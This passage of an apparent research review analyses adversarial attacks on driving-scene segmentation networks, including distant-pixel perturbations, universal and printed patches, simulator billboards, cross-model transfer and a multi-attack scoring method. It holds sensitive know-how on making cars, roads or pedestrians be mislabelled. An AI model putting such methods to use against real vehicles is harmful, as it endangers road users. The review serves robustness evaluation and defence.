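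This test gave the attacker a lot of room, because the static classes fill most of the image and run right up to the edges of the cars. To see how far the influence travels, Nakka and Salzmann then changed only static pixels at least d pixels from anything movable, with ε at 0.5. The percentages again show successful relabelling:

| Network | d = 0 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
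| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRNet | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

A gap of 50 pixels between the traffic and the closest changed pixel protected FCN almost completely, but PSANet still relabelled nearly half the traffic when the gap was 150 pixels, about a seventh of the image's width.

In these long-range attacks, the largest change to a pixel value was between a quarter and a half of the full range, or roughly 64 to 125 steps out of 255. The results show that distant pixels can control the labels of cars in these networks, but not that a barely visible change can do it from so far away. Success also depended on how the perturbation was limited. When Nakka and Salzmann limited its overall size, the success rate at 150 pixels was 44% for PSANet but zero for PSPNet.

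Some of the decline with distance probably comes from the shrinking mask, since fewer pixels lie far from all traffic. In the attacks on FCN, the largest change was 0.38 at 50, 100 and 150 pixels, but the overall size of the perturbation halved between 50 and 150. Overall size grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, so the attacker may have had only about a quarter as many pixels available at 150 as at 50. A test with a mask of constant area would separate the effect of distance from that of mask size.

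### Small areas and one patch for every image

To find which parts of the static background an attacker would alter, Nakka and Salzmann divided it into rectangles of 60 × 120 pixels and penalised the size of the perturbation within each one. This "group sparsity" penalty pushes the perturbation to zero in most rectangles and leaves it where it has the most influence. They then kept the rectangles with the strongest perturbations and optimised those perturbations again without the penalty.

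With a quarter of the static area perturbed, the attack relabelled 78% of the traffic in PSANet, 70% in PSPNet, 64% in DANet, 23% in DRNet and 12% in FCN. With 5% of the area perturbed, it relabelled 44% in PSANet, 21% in both PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% in DRNet and 1% in FCN. This experiment tests how small the changed area can be, but not how far it can be from the traffic, because the chosen rectangles could lie right beside a car.

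For the same search on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, the main paper prints exactly the same percentages as for Cityscapes, which looks like a copying error. The supplement gives 13% for FCN and 68% for PSANet at the smallest area. FCN is less vulnerable than PSANet in both versions, but the size of the gap on Pascal VOC is uncertain.

All these attacks fit the perturbation to one image. A universal attack uses the same perturbation on every image, which is harder but closer to what someone could put up in a street. Nakka and Salzmann optimised a rectangle in the centre of the picture on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on the other 400 in the validation set. It was untargeted and aimed at the whole image. The table shows the percentage of all pixels whose labels changed:

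| Network | Patch covers 1.0% of image | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| DRNet | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
| PSANet | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

The counts include pixels under the patch. At the largest patch size, these could account for up to half of the changed pixels for FCN. They are only a small share for PSANet, where a patch covering 1% of the image changed the labels of 37% of the pixels. PSPNet was as easy to attack as PSANet when the perturbation was tailored to a single image, but it resisted small universal patches and failed only when the patch covered 9% of the image.

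### Accuracy and exposure to attack

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, because the context that improves their accuracy also spreads the perturbation's effect to distant regions. Their best evidence comes from comparing FCN with PSPNet and PSANet. All three use the same 50-layer backbone and come from the same release, so they differ mainly in how they gather context. At ε = 0.01, the attack succeeded on 29% of the traffic pixels in FCN and 85% in the other two.

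Accuracy is a poor predictor of vulnerability. DRNet had a slightly lower clean mIoU than FCN and was almost twice as vulnerable at the same ε. PSPNet and PSANet were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the smallest universal patch changed 3% of the labels in PSPNet and 37% in PSANet.

The clearest exception is a U-Net that Nakka and Salzmann describe in their supplement. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages to capture wider context, then enlarges it again. This one reached only 33.7% mIoU, yet the attack relabelled 76% of its traffic pixels at ε = 0.01, and 47% from 150 pixels away, the same as PSANet. An inaccurate network can therefore still be highly vulnerable. Weak training may have contributed, because labels predicted with low confidence are easier to change.

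The results fit the explanation based on context better than the one based on accuracy. An indirect attack needs a path from the changed pixels to the target, and FCN seems to have only a short one. But networks that gather context from the whole image also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. DANet, which uses self-attention, was much harder to fool with a universal patch than PSANet, so having a long path doesn't by itself determine how much damage an attack does.

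### Patches pasted into street images

Nakka and Salzmann suggest that a small sticker in a fixed place could make cars disappear from a network's output, but they did not print one. A camera in a moving car sees a sticker at changing sizes and angles, and in changing light. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini et al., 2022) and *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti et al., 2022) tested patches meant to survive such changes.

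They optimised each patch over many images while randomly varying its size and position and adding noise, a method known as expectation over transformation. They then pasted the patch near the centre of full-size Cityscapes images and compared its effect with that of a random pattern of the same size. Rossolini and colleagues calculated mIoU only on pixels outside the patch, so their scores measure harm to parts of the image that the attacker left alone. Each cell gives the score in per cent with a random pattern, then with the adversarial patch:

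| Network | One patch, 2.1% of image | One patch, 3.8% | One patch, 8.6% | Two patches, 8.6% in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 76 → 62 | 75 → 55 | 75 → 43 | 68 → 21 |
| BiSeNet | 67 → 48 | 67 → 32 | 65 → 22 | 60 → 20 |
| DDRNet | 77 → 70 | 77 → 63 | 76 → 53 | 72 → 35 |

Every adversarial patch did far more damage than a random one. Splitting the largest patch into two strengthened the attack against ICNet and DDRNet but made little difference against BiSeNet. At the two smaller sizes, a single patch worked better against BiSeNet.

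Nesti and colleagues also tested PSPNet, which is too slow for real-time use. The largest patch reduced its mIoU from 67% to 1%. This agrees with Nakka and Salzmann's finding that PSPNet is highly vulnerable to large universal patches. But DDRNet also has a pyramid pooling module and was the most robust of the four networks, so pooling over the whole image does not by itself make a network easy to attack.

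The scores don't measure how far the damage spread. In their supplementary material, Nesti and colleagues describe example images in which the patch ruins PSPNet's whole prediction. In DDRNet and ICNet, the distortion covers smaller areas close to the patch, and BiSeNet falls in between. Neither study measured error as a function of distance, which Nakka and Salzmann had done.

Rossolini and colleagues also tried to force particular mistakes using two patches. Patches optimised for a single image made BiSeNet and DDRNet label nearly all the road as sidewalk. The intersection over union for road fell from 96% to 7% in BiSeNet and from 97% to zero in DDRNet, but only to 81% in ICNet. Hiding pedestrians was harder, and scores for that class fell from 48–65% to 19–30%.

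Most of these targeted attacks failed when the same patches had to work on every image. The road score still fell to 12% in DDRNet and 37% in BiSeNet, while the pedestrian score fell by 1 to 15 points, depending on the network. DDRNet was the hardest of the three to damage with an untargeted patch but the most vulnerable to the targeted attack on the road, so a network's robustness to one kind of attack does not reliably predict its robustness to another.

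### Billboards in a driving simulator

To make the test more realistic, Nesti and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, and put the patches, each measuring 3.75 × 7.5 metres, on virtual billboards beside three streets. The simulator applied its own lighting and perspective when rendering the billboard from each camera position. Nesti and colleagues also tried a stronger, scene-specific method that uses the exact positions of the camera and the billboard to optimise the patch.

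Patches optimised without random transformations were the strongest in the digital test. The largest cut DDRNet's mIoU to 9%, compared with 45% for a patch optimised with transformations. On the virtual billboards, however, they lowered mIoU by at most 2 points more than a random pattern did. A perturbation that works in a fixed position on a digital image can therefore be almost useless as an object in a scene. Nakka and Salzmann also optimised their perturbations without such transformations, which casts doubt on whether they would work as stickers.

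The scene-specific patches did better. Rossolini and colleagues repeated the test with two billboards of the same size, which doubled the total area. The table shows the points of mIoU lost compared with random patterns, for one billboard and then for two:

| Network | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 10 |
| BiSeNet | 13, 16 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| DDRNet | 5, 9 | 13, 11 | 6, 8 |

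The average loss was 5.7 points with one billboard and 7.2 with two. Most of the gains from the second billboard were small, although Rossolini and colleagues write that it greatly improved the attack. The location mattered more than the second billboard. BiSeNet lost 13 points to a single billboard on the first street and 2 points on each of the other streets. Patches made for no particular scene caused an average loss of 4.7 points with one billboard and only 1 point with two.

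In Nesti and colleagues' digital test, the smallest patch lowered the same three networks' scores by 8 to 18 points, and the largest lowered them by 20 to 35. The patches were therefore much less effective in the simulator, although the conditions were not equal. The researchers had to retrain the networks on simulated images, and the scores were only 39% to 66% even with random patterns on the billboards. The simulator scores also include the billboard itself, whose size in the image changes as the car moves.

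Nesti and colleagues report that the errors mostly stayed around the billboard. The errors covered larger areas and reached farther in BiSeNet than in ICNet, but even ICNet missed parts of the sidewalk when the billboard was close to the camera. An error near the patch can still be dangerous if the patch is next to the road.

### A poster on a real street

The physical evidence is much more limited. The team collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera while driving around their city, and used them to optimise a patch against ICNet. They printed the patch as a 1 × 2 metre poster, put it up in the street, and compared it with a printed random pattern. The optimised poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, while the random one did not. Distant parts of the image kept their labels.

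Nesti and colleagues could not report mIoU for the street images because they had no ground-truth labels. Rossolini and colleagues instead made a copy of each frame with the poster covered in white pixels, then counted how many pixels outside the poster were labeled differently in the original and the copy. In the earlier frames of one drive toward the poster, fewer than 15% were. The effect grew as the car came closer and the poster filled more of the image.

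This measure shows how much the poster changed the prediction, but not whether each change was an error. It can't be compared directly with the losses in Cityscapes or CARLA. The poster was about one fourteenth the area of the simulated billboard because larger prints were too expensive, so its weaker effect may be due partly to size. The team also needed a quiet street where ICNet already worked well, and they could not control the weather.

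Nesti and colleagues argue that the results cast doubt on the practical importance of such attacks. They are more cautious in the supplement, where they note that the poster was smaller than billboards that could legally stand beside a road. A test of one poster on one convolutional network shows only that this attack worked at close range and that its effects stayed mostly local.

### Patches made for a different network

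In all the patch attacks so far, the attacker had full access to the network, which is needed to calculate gradients. Someone attacking a commercial car may have to optimise a patch on another network and hope that it also works on the car's network.

Nesti and colleagues made patches for ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet and PSPNet and tested each patch on all four networks, using Cityscapes images with 3.8% of the area covered. Compared with random patterns, a patch lowered mIoU by an average of 28 points on the network it was made for and by about 5 points on the others. DDRNet was an exception, losing 12 points with its own patch and 9 with the patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet. On the simulated billboards, patches had close to no effect on networks they weren't made for in nearly every case.

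*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to seven networks, including SegFormer. Each patch covered 200 × 200 pixels in the centre of the image, or 1.9% of its area. The patches seriously harmed some of the networks they were made for, but no patch lowered any other network's score by more than a quarter of a point. Even the three PIDNets, which share a design, were unaffected by each other's patches.

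A year later, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, made one patch that harmed both families. They optimised it first on SegFormer and then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, and added a term that favours changes which help against both. They placed it around poles, where SegFormer's predictions were least certain. The table gives the points of mIoU that each network lost compared with a random patch:

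| Network | Patch made for this network (Shekhar and colleagues) | Worst patch made for another network (Shekhar and colleagues) | OmniPatch (Aggarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 8.6 | 0.2 | 13.5 (used in training) |
| PIDNet-M | 13.0 | 0.1 | 12.3 |
| PIDNet-L | 10.8 | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| ICNet | 3.5 | 0.2 | not tested |
| BiSeNetV1 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
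| SegFormer | 36.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 (used in training) |

OmniPatch shows that a patch can transfer between these networks, although transfer failed in the 2025 study. PIDNet-M, PIDNet-L and both BiSeNets were not used to train the patch, yet each lost between 6.5 and 14.7 points. The BiSeNets are the better test of transfer because the two PIDNets are closely related to the network that was used.

The evidence for transfer between the two families is weaker than the name suggests. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the patch on only one transformer, SegFormer, which they had also used to make it. Placement may also account for some of the gain, since they found that putting the patch in an uncertain region worked better than in the centre, where Shekhar and colleagues had put theirs. All the tests were digital, and Aggarwal and colleagues say physical experiments are still needed.

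### Local errors in convolutional networks and distant ones in transformers

Shekhar and colleagues report that patches cause local errors in convolutional networks, whereas in SegFormer, self-attention spreads the errors to distant regions. In their example, the SegFormer patch in the centre of the image causes the model to label sky and vegetation at the left and top as "building". The patches for PIDNet-L, ICNet and BiSeNetV1 mainly change the labels around them.

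That claim rests on four example images, one for each patch, with no measurement of distance. The drop in mIoU can't substitute for that measurement. BiSeNetV2, a convolutional network that does not appear in the examples, lost more than SegFormer, 38.5 points against 36.3. A loss that large from a patch covering 1.9% of the image suggests errors well beyond the patch's surroundings, but mIoU can also fall sharply if the network mislabels a moderate area as a rare class.

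Other studies conflict with a simple division between convolutional and transformer networks. Nakka and Salzmann changed the labels that PSPNet, a convolutional network, assigned to 60% of traffic pixels by perturbing regions at least 100 pixels away. Aggarwal and colleagues, relying on example images, describe the errors from OmniPatch as centred on the patch in every network, including SegFormer, a transformer.

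Both convolutional networks and transformers can therefore make errors far from the perturbed region. The real-time convolutional networks in the physical and simulated tests mostly made local errors, but none of those tests included a transformer. SegFormer's large loss from its own patch is still striking because, in the 14-model benchmark, its clean pixels were the least affected by noise, snow and brightness changes elsewhere in the image.

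## Repeated attacks on the same region

SegFormer also did badly when Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attacked the networks in their own benchmark. When they perturbed a small square in the centre of the image, SegFormer-B1 lost two thirds of its accuracy on the pixels outside the square, while the convolutional networks lost between a fifth and a third. The researchers attacked the same square three times and counted a pixel as wrong if the network misclassified it in any of the three attacks. The scores therefore reflect all the pixels misclassified across the three attacks, which can be far more than are misclassified in any one attacked image.

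### Why one attack misses vulnerable pixels

An untargeted attack aims to increase the total loss over the fooling region, so it has a separate goal for each pixel there.

The goals of fooling different pixels can conflict. Suppose that raising one colour value slightly would change the losses of three pixels by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4. The total change is +0.1, so the attack raises the value, even though this makes the third pixel harder to fool. An image of 512 × 1024 pixels has about 524,000 such goals, one per pixel, but an attacker limited to a square of 100 × 100 pixels can change only 30,000 colour values.

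Pixels that already have the wrong label can make the problem worse. With cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. This size is 0.1 for a pixel the network still labels correctly with p = 0.9, and 0.9 for a mislabeled pixel with p = 0.1. Other things being equal, the mislabeled pixel has nine times as much influence on the attack's next step, although changing it further gains the attacker nothing.

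Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues demonstrate the conflict on example images. In one, they perturbed a central square of 100 × 100 pixels with a bound of 32/255 and attacked the road, sky and car pixels separately. Each attack produced a different pattern of errors. When they attacked all the classes at once, the errors closely resembled those from the attack on the road alone. They suggest that this happened because road filled most of the image. In a sum over pixels, a class with 200,000 pixels can outweigh one with 2,000, so a general attack may leave the segmentation of a pedestrian unchanged even if an attack aimed at the pedestrian would succeed.

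The conflict also occurs within a single class. In another example, the researchers attacked all the car pixels but fooled only some. They removed those pixels from the fooling region and attacked again, which fooled more car pixels, and a third attack fooled still more. They conclude that the pixels fooled earlier had hindered the attack on the others.

Beyond these individual examples, there is wider evidence that standard attacks miss weaknesses. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* combines several attacks with different objectives and finds that evaluations using earlier attacks severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation networks. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues instead keep the same kind of attack but change which pixels it tries to make the network misclassify.

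### The algorithm, line by line

They call their method region-aware multi-attack adversarial analysis. It takes an image x, its true labels y, a network and a number of attacks, and it keeps a record of labels that it updates after each attack. With simpler symbols than the original, the printed algorithm works as follows:

1. Predict the labels of the clean image and copy them into the record, O (lines 1 and 2).
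2. Set C to 1 at every pixel with the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Use C as the first fooling region, F (lines 3 and 4).
3. Begin an attack round by removing from F any pixel that is no longer in C: F ← F × C (line 6).
4. Perturb the chosen square to raise the loss over the pixels in F (line 7).
5. Predict the labels of the attacked image. Set K to 1 where they are still correct and 0 elsewhere (lines 8 and 9).
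6. Find the newly fooled pixels: W ← (1 − K) × C (line 10).
7. Remove them from the set of pixels that have survived so far: C ← K × C (line 11).
8. Update the record: O ← C × O + W × new labels (line 12).
9. Go back to step 3 until all the attacks are done, then score O against the true labels (line 14).

A pixel that leaves C never returns to it, even if the network labels it correctly under a later attack. With one attack, the method is the same as a standard attack on every pixel that the network originally labelled correctly.

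The first fooling region includes pixels inside the perturbed square. These are easy to fool, so most of them should drop out after the first attack. The researchers score only the pixels outside the square, because almost any network's accuracy falls close to zero inside it.

### What the cumulative score means

Suppose the network correctly labels ten pixels outside the square in the clean image. The first attack makes it mislabel pixels 1 to 6. The second attack targets only the remaining four and makes the network mislabel pixels 7 to 9. Pixels 1 to 6 return to their correct labels because the attack no longer targets them.

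| Pixels | Clean image | First attacked image | Second attacked image | Cumulative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 7 to 9 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 100% | 40% | 70% | 10% |

The cumulative record has nine wrong pixels, but neither image has more than six. An accuracy of 10% means that for each of nine of the ten pixels, the attacker has found at least one perturbation that makes it wrong, but not necessarily one that makes all nine wrong together. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues state this and describe the record as a worst case for each pixel.

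The difference matters for objects because a driving system might well brake when only half of a pedestrian is labelled correctly. If one attack causes the left half to be mislabelled and another the right half, the combined record contains no pedestrian. A camera would deliver only one of the two images, and in either of them half of the pedestrian would still have the correct label.

The cumulative score is more useful for showing that a pixel's label is safe. A pixel classified correctly under one attack may be misclassified under the next, so testing a single attack can make the label seem safer than it is. Accuracy on the most damaging image would be a better measure of the harm from one perturbed image. Line 8 of the algorithm already predicts the labels of every attacked image, so reporting both scores would take almost no extra computation.

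### A possible error in the printed update

The update in line 12 has a flaw that may affect the scores. If the first attack fools a pixel, that pixel is no longer in C in the second round, and it isn't newly fooled, so C and W are both 0 there. The line then sets the pixel's recorded label to 0. The same happens in the first round to every pixel that the network already labelled wrongly in the clean image.

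This is harmless if the classes are numbered from 1, as in the study's definitions, because 0 then matches no true label and the pixel still counts as wrong. But code for Cityscapes often numbers the 19 classes from 0 to 18, with road as 0. Under that numbering, a road pixel fooled by the first attack would count as correct again after the second. If all ten pixels in the example above were road, the final accuracy would be 70% instead of 10%.

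The published results make this error unlikely. After five attacks, SegFormer had lost about 95% of its clean accuracy outside the square. With the error, every road pixel fooled in the first four rounds would have counted as correct at the end, and road is so common in Cityscapes that a loss of 95% would have been almost impossible. Still, anyone who reuses the method should check how the released code handles this step. A safer update keeps the existing label wherever a pixel isn't newly fooled:

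O ← (1 − W) × O + W × new labels

The choice of wrong label also affects mIoU, which penalises the class that wrongly gains a pixel. The record's mIoU would therefore depend on which attack fooled each pixel first, and it would describe a combination of labels that the network may never have produced for any image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues nevertheless write that their analysis needs no significant changes to support mIoU.

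### How much accuracy the networks lost

The main tests used squares of 100 × 100 and 200 × 200 pixels in the centre of the image, perturbation bounds of 16/255 and 32/255, and three attacks of 50 steps each. The attacks had full access to the network and fitted each perturbation to a single image, so the tests measure how sensitive the networks are under conditions that favour the attacker.

The researchers don't state the size of the images after shrinking, but they say they followed Nakka and Salzmann, who used 512 × 1024 pixels. At that size, the smaller square covers 1.9% of the image and the larger one 7.6%. At the full Cityscapes resolution, they would cover only 0.5% and 1.9%.

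An earlier version of the study prints the scores of ten networks. These are the accuracies outside the square, in per cent, that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report there:

| Network | Clean | 100 px, 16/255 | 100 px, 32/255 | 200 px, 16/255 | 200 px, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet-R101 | 74 | 58 | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| BiSeNet-X39 | 61 | 48 | 45 | 32 | 26 |
| DDRNet23-slim | 71 | 50 | 46 | 24 | 14 |
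| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 67 | 51 | 48 | 33 | 28 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 72 | 58 | 56 | 43 | 37 |
| ICNet | 66 | 49 | 46 | 33 | 29 |
| PIDNet-M | 71 | 51 | 48 | 27 | 21 |
| PSPNet | 74 | 50 | 44 | 11 | 6 |
| SegFormer-B1 | 73 | 25 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 71 | 31 | 22 | 11 | 5 |

The clean scores in the table are for the smaller square, and those for the larger square are one point higher. All of them are 7 to 10 points below the same networks' clean scores in the natural tests. Leaving out the central 2% of the pixels could not lower accuracy by as much as a point, so something else must differ between the two sets of tests, and the study gives no explanation. Comparing the share of accuracy that each network lost is therefore safer than comparing scores directly across the two sets.

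With the smaller square, which covered about one fiftieth of the image, both SegFormers did much worse than every other network. SegFormer-B1 fell from 73% to 25% at the lower bound and to 17% at the higher one. The convolutional networks kept between 48% and 58% at the lower bound. DeepLabV3-ResNet and BiSeNet-R101 kept the most, losing 14 and 16 points.

PSPNet's lower-bound accuracy was 50% against the small square but only 11% against the large one, about the same as SegFormer's. Nakka and Salzmann saw the same dependence on size with their universal patches. If only the small square had been tested, PSPNet would have looked fairly robust, like the other convolutional networks.

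Enlarging the square lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy much more than loosening the bound did. Their average accuracy against the small square was 52% with a bound of 16/255. Doubling the bound lowered it to 49%, while making the square four times as large lowered it to 31%. Requiring a perturbation to be faint therefore does little to limit an attacker who can choose a larger area.

### More attacks and more steps

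Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues ran one to five attacks, each with 50 steps, a bound of 16/255 and the larger square. They report the RCE, which here is the share of originally correct pixels outside the square that at least one attack made incorrect. For the SegFormers, the RCE rose from about 0.6 with one attack to about 0.95 with five.

The first attack accounts for most of the total, and the other four together add about 0.35. Those additions count only new pixels, so they don't show how much damage each later image does. In an example with PSPNet, the third attack disrupted the prediction across the whole image, while the first two did less. In a SegFormer example, successive attacks damaged different classes, which is closer to the case of the ten pixels.

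Five attacks of 50 steps use 250 gradient calculations, while one attack uses 50. The additional damage could therefore come from the longer search, from removing the fooled pixels, or from counting a pixel as wrong if any of the five attempts succeeds. Two further tests would help separate these causes: a single attack of 250 steps, and five attacks from different starting points that all keep the original fooling region and use the same cumulative scoring. If removing the fooled pixels causes the additional damage, the published method should do clearly more damage than either test.

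The researchers tested longer attacks, but always in sets of three. They tried between 20 and 250 steps per attack, and the error kept increasing at 200 and 250. They chose 50 steps because computing gradients for large images takes a lot of time and memory, and because they found 50 enough to compare networks consistently.

That choice may be reasonable for ranking the networks, but a score after 50 steps isn't a true worst case, because a longer search would find more vulnerable pixels. The main scores can therefore overstate the damage from one image while understating how many pixels a more determined attacker could fool.

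### Centre and corner

All these attacks changed the centre of the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues chose it as the worst position for standard convolutional networks, because a central perturbation lies within the receptive fields of the most pixels. They then moved the larger square to the bottom-left corner, kept the bound at 16/255 and measured how much the RCE fell.

SegFormer's error hardly depended on the square's position. The convolutional networks varied more, but the differences were still small in the two reported examples. With the square in the corner instead of the center, the RCE was about 0.05 lower for BiSeNet-R101 and about 0.06 lower for PSPNet. In the main tests, which used the central square, these networks had RCEs of 0.44 and 0.85. If the corner test also used three attacks, moving the square to the corner reduced the damage by only about a ninth for BiSeNet-R101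 and a fourteenth for PSPNet.

If a perturbation could change labels only within 100 pixels of the square, moving the square from the middle of the image to a corner should have reduced the losses much more. A central square of 200 × 200 pixels has 120,000 pixels around it within that distance, but only 50,000 of them, or 58% fewer, would remain in a corner because most of the surrounding area would lie outside the image. The actual losses fell so little that the perturbations probably influenced labels across much of the image, in BiSeNet-R101 as well as in PSPNet.

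This is only indirect evidence about distance, because the corner and the centre show different parts of the street and some labels are easier to change than others. Cumulative scoring can also hide a weaker effect, since three attempts may change a distant pixel's label when a single attempt would not. Scoring each pixel by its distance from the square would test the effect of distance directly.

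### Testing the reversal between the two families

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues conclude that transformers resist natural corruption and are highly vulnerable to localized attacks, while convolutional networks show the opposite pattern. The two tests behind this conclusion differ in more than the cause of the corruption:

| | Natural test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted area | half of the image on average | about 2% or 8%, at 512 × 1024 pixels |
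| Position | random blocks, new for each image | one square in the centre |
| Repeated runs | average of five | a pixel counts as wrong if any attack fools it |
| Scored pixels | inside and outside | outside only |

Even a single 256 × 256 pixel block in the natural test is larger than the biggest square in the adversarial test. The sizes of the losses are even harder to compare because the two tests use different scoring. In the example with ten pixels, the two attacked images had accuracies of 40% and 70%. Averaging them, as the natural test does with its runs, would give 55%, but the cumulative score is 10%.

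These differences don't invalidate a comparison between networks within each test, because every network faced the same area, position and scoring. The next table gives the share of clean accuracy that each network lost outside the corrupted area. The noise is at severity 5 and the attacks have a bound of 16/255:

| Network | Noise on half the image (%) | Attack on 100 px square (%) | Attack on 200 px square (%) |
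|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 4 | 66 | 86 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 8 | 56 | 85 |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 14 | 22 | 44 |
| PIDNet-M | 20 | 28 | 63 |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 25 | 24 | 51 |
| PSPNet | 27 | 32 | 85 |
| DDRNet23-slim | 28 | 30 | 67 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 28 | 19 | 41 |
| ICNet | 34 | 26 | 51 |
| BiSeNet-X39 | 39 | 21 | 48 |

SegFormer's results did reverse in these tests, with both versions losing the least under noise and the most under attack with the smaller square, by a wide margin each time. The natural damage covered far more of the image, so the size of the corrupted area can't explain why SegFormer did so much worse under attack.

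Cumulative scoring doesn't account for the whole difference either. SegFormer lost about 60% of its accuracy after just one attack on the larger square. Five of the eight convolutional networks in the table lost less than that after three attacks, so they must also have lost less after one, since a single attack can't fool more pixels than all three together. The other three networks, PIDNet-M, DDRNet23-slim and PSPNet, lost more than 60% after three attacks, so comparing them with SegFormer would require their results after one attack.

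The reversal isn't a general rule, since the convolutional networks that lost little under noise did not consistently lose the most under attack. BiSeNet-R101 did comparatively well in both tests. PSPNet had an average loss under noise and was as vulnerable as SegFormer to the larger square. Across the eight convolutional networks, the rank correlation between the losses under noise and under attack with the smaller square is −0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few networks.

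The contrast is therefore between two small versions of SegFormer and a varied group of convolutional networks, at least one of which can fail just as badly.

A fairer comparison of natural and adversarial damage would corrupt the same pixels in both tests. Researchers could add random noise to the central square, with the same bound as the attack, and count a pixel as wrong if any of three random draws changed its label. They could also run the attack on the randomly placed blocks of the natural test. Mild noise on half the image lowered SegFormer-B1's score outside the noisy blocks by less than a point, so random noise in a small central square would probably have little effect. If so, nearly all of the 48 points that SegFormer-B1 lost to the smaller square would be due to the pattern the attack computed.

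## Why attention can resist noise and yet fail under attack

The usual explanation for SegFormer's mixed results is that self-attention computes each token's weight from the image. A noisy token tends to get little weight, but an attacker can design one that gets a lot of weight at every position. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues offer this explanation for their benchmark results but don't test it. Experiments on image classifiers and other segmentation networks support the claim about attacks fairly well, but there is much less evidence for the claim about noise.

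### How one token can dominate

In self-attention, the weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(zᵢₘ) over all positions m), with zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The score zᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. Because of the exponential, adding 1 to a score multiplies its term by about 2.7, so a key with a moderately higher score than the others gets far more weight.

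Suppose an image has 196 tokens and, for some position, 195 of them have a score of 0. The weight on the remaining token then depends on its own score as follows:

| Score of the remaining token | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weight | 0.07% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 22% | 67% | 94% |

At a score of 8, one token's value makes up almost all of the output at this position, and the other 195 tokens share 6% of the weight. Each position has its own query, so an attacker who wants to change the whole image needs a key that matches many different queries.

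Noise is unlikely to produce a key that closely matches a query, because queries and keys have many dimensions. In 64 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.12 with any given query. An attacker, however, can follow the gradient to adjust the key until it matches.

But the formula doesn't guarantee that noise gets less weight than usual. A noisy token with a score of 0 in the example still gets its ordinary share of the weight, and if half the tokens were noisy in this way, they would get half the weight. To filter out noise, the network must have learned keys that give damaged tokens lower scores than clean ones.

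### A matched comparison on ImageNet

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares transformers with convolutional networks at classifying ImageNet photographs. It pairs two sizes of DeiT, a transformer, with two sizes of ResNet, a convolutional network, and trains the ResNets with the same settings as the DeiTs. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and 79.9% accuracy, while ResNet50 has 25 million and 78.8%. The smaller pair is less closely matched, since DeiT-tiny has 5 million parameters and 72.2% accuracy, while ResNet18 has 12 million and 69.4%.

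The images measured 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 196 tokens of 16 × 16. For the natural test, the researchers took 10,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, chose tokens at random and applied 15 types of ImageNet-C corruption to them at the highest severity. For the adversarial test, they replaced one to four tokens with a computed pattern, using 10,000 steps and no tight bound on the pixel values. The table gives the percentage of images that each network then misclassified:

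| Network | 32 tokens corrupted | 96 | 160 | All 196 | 1 token attacked | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

With about half the tokens corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet50 18.2%. When an attack changed a single token, half a percent of the image, DeiT-small did worse, misclassifying 61.5% compared with ResNet50's 30.6%. The networks in each pair had the same training, so different training settings can't explain the reversal.

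The natural results also suggest that DeiT depends on the clean tokens. Corrupting the last 36 clean tokens out of 196 added 17 points to DeiT-small's error rate but only 6 to ResNet50's, and 20 points to DeiT-tiny's but only 5 to ResNet18's. DeiT-small still led by 11 points with no clean tokens left, so part of its advantage must have another source.

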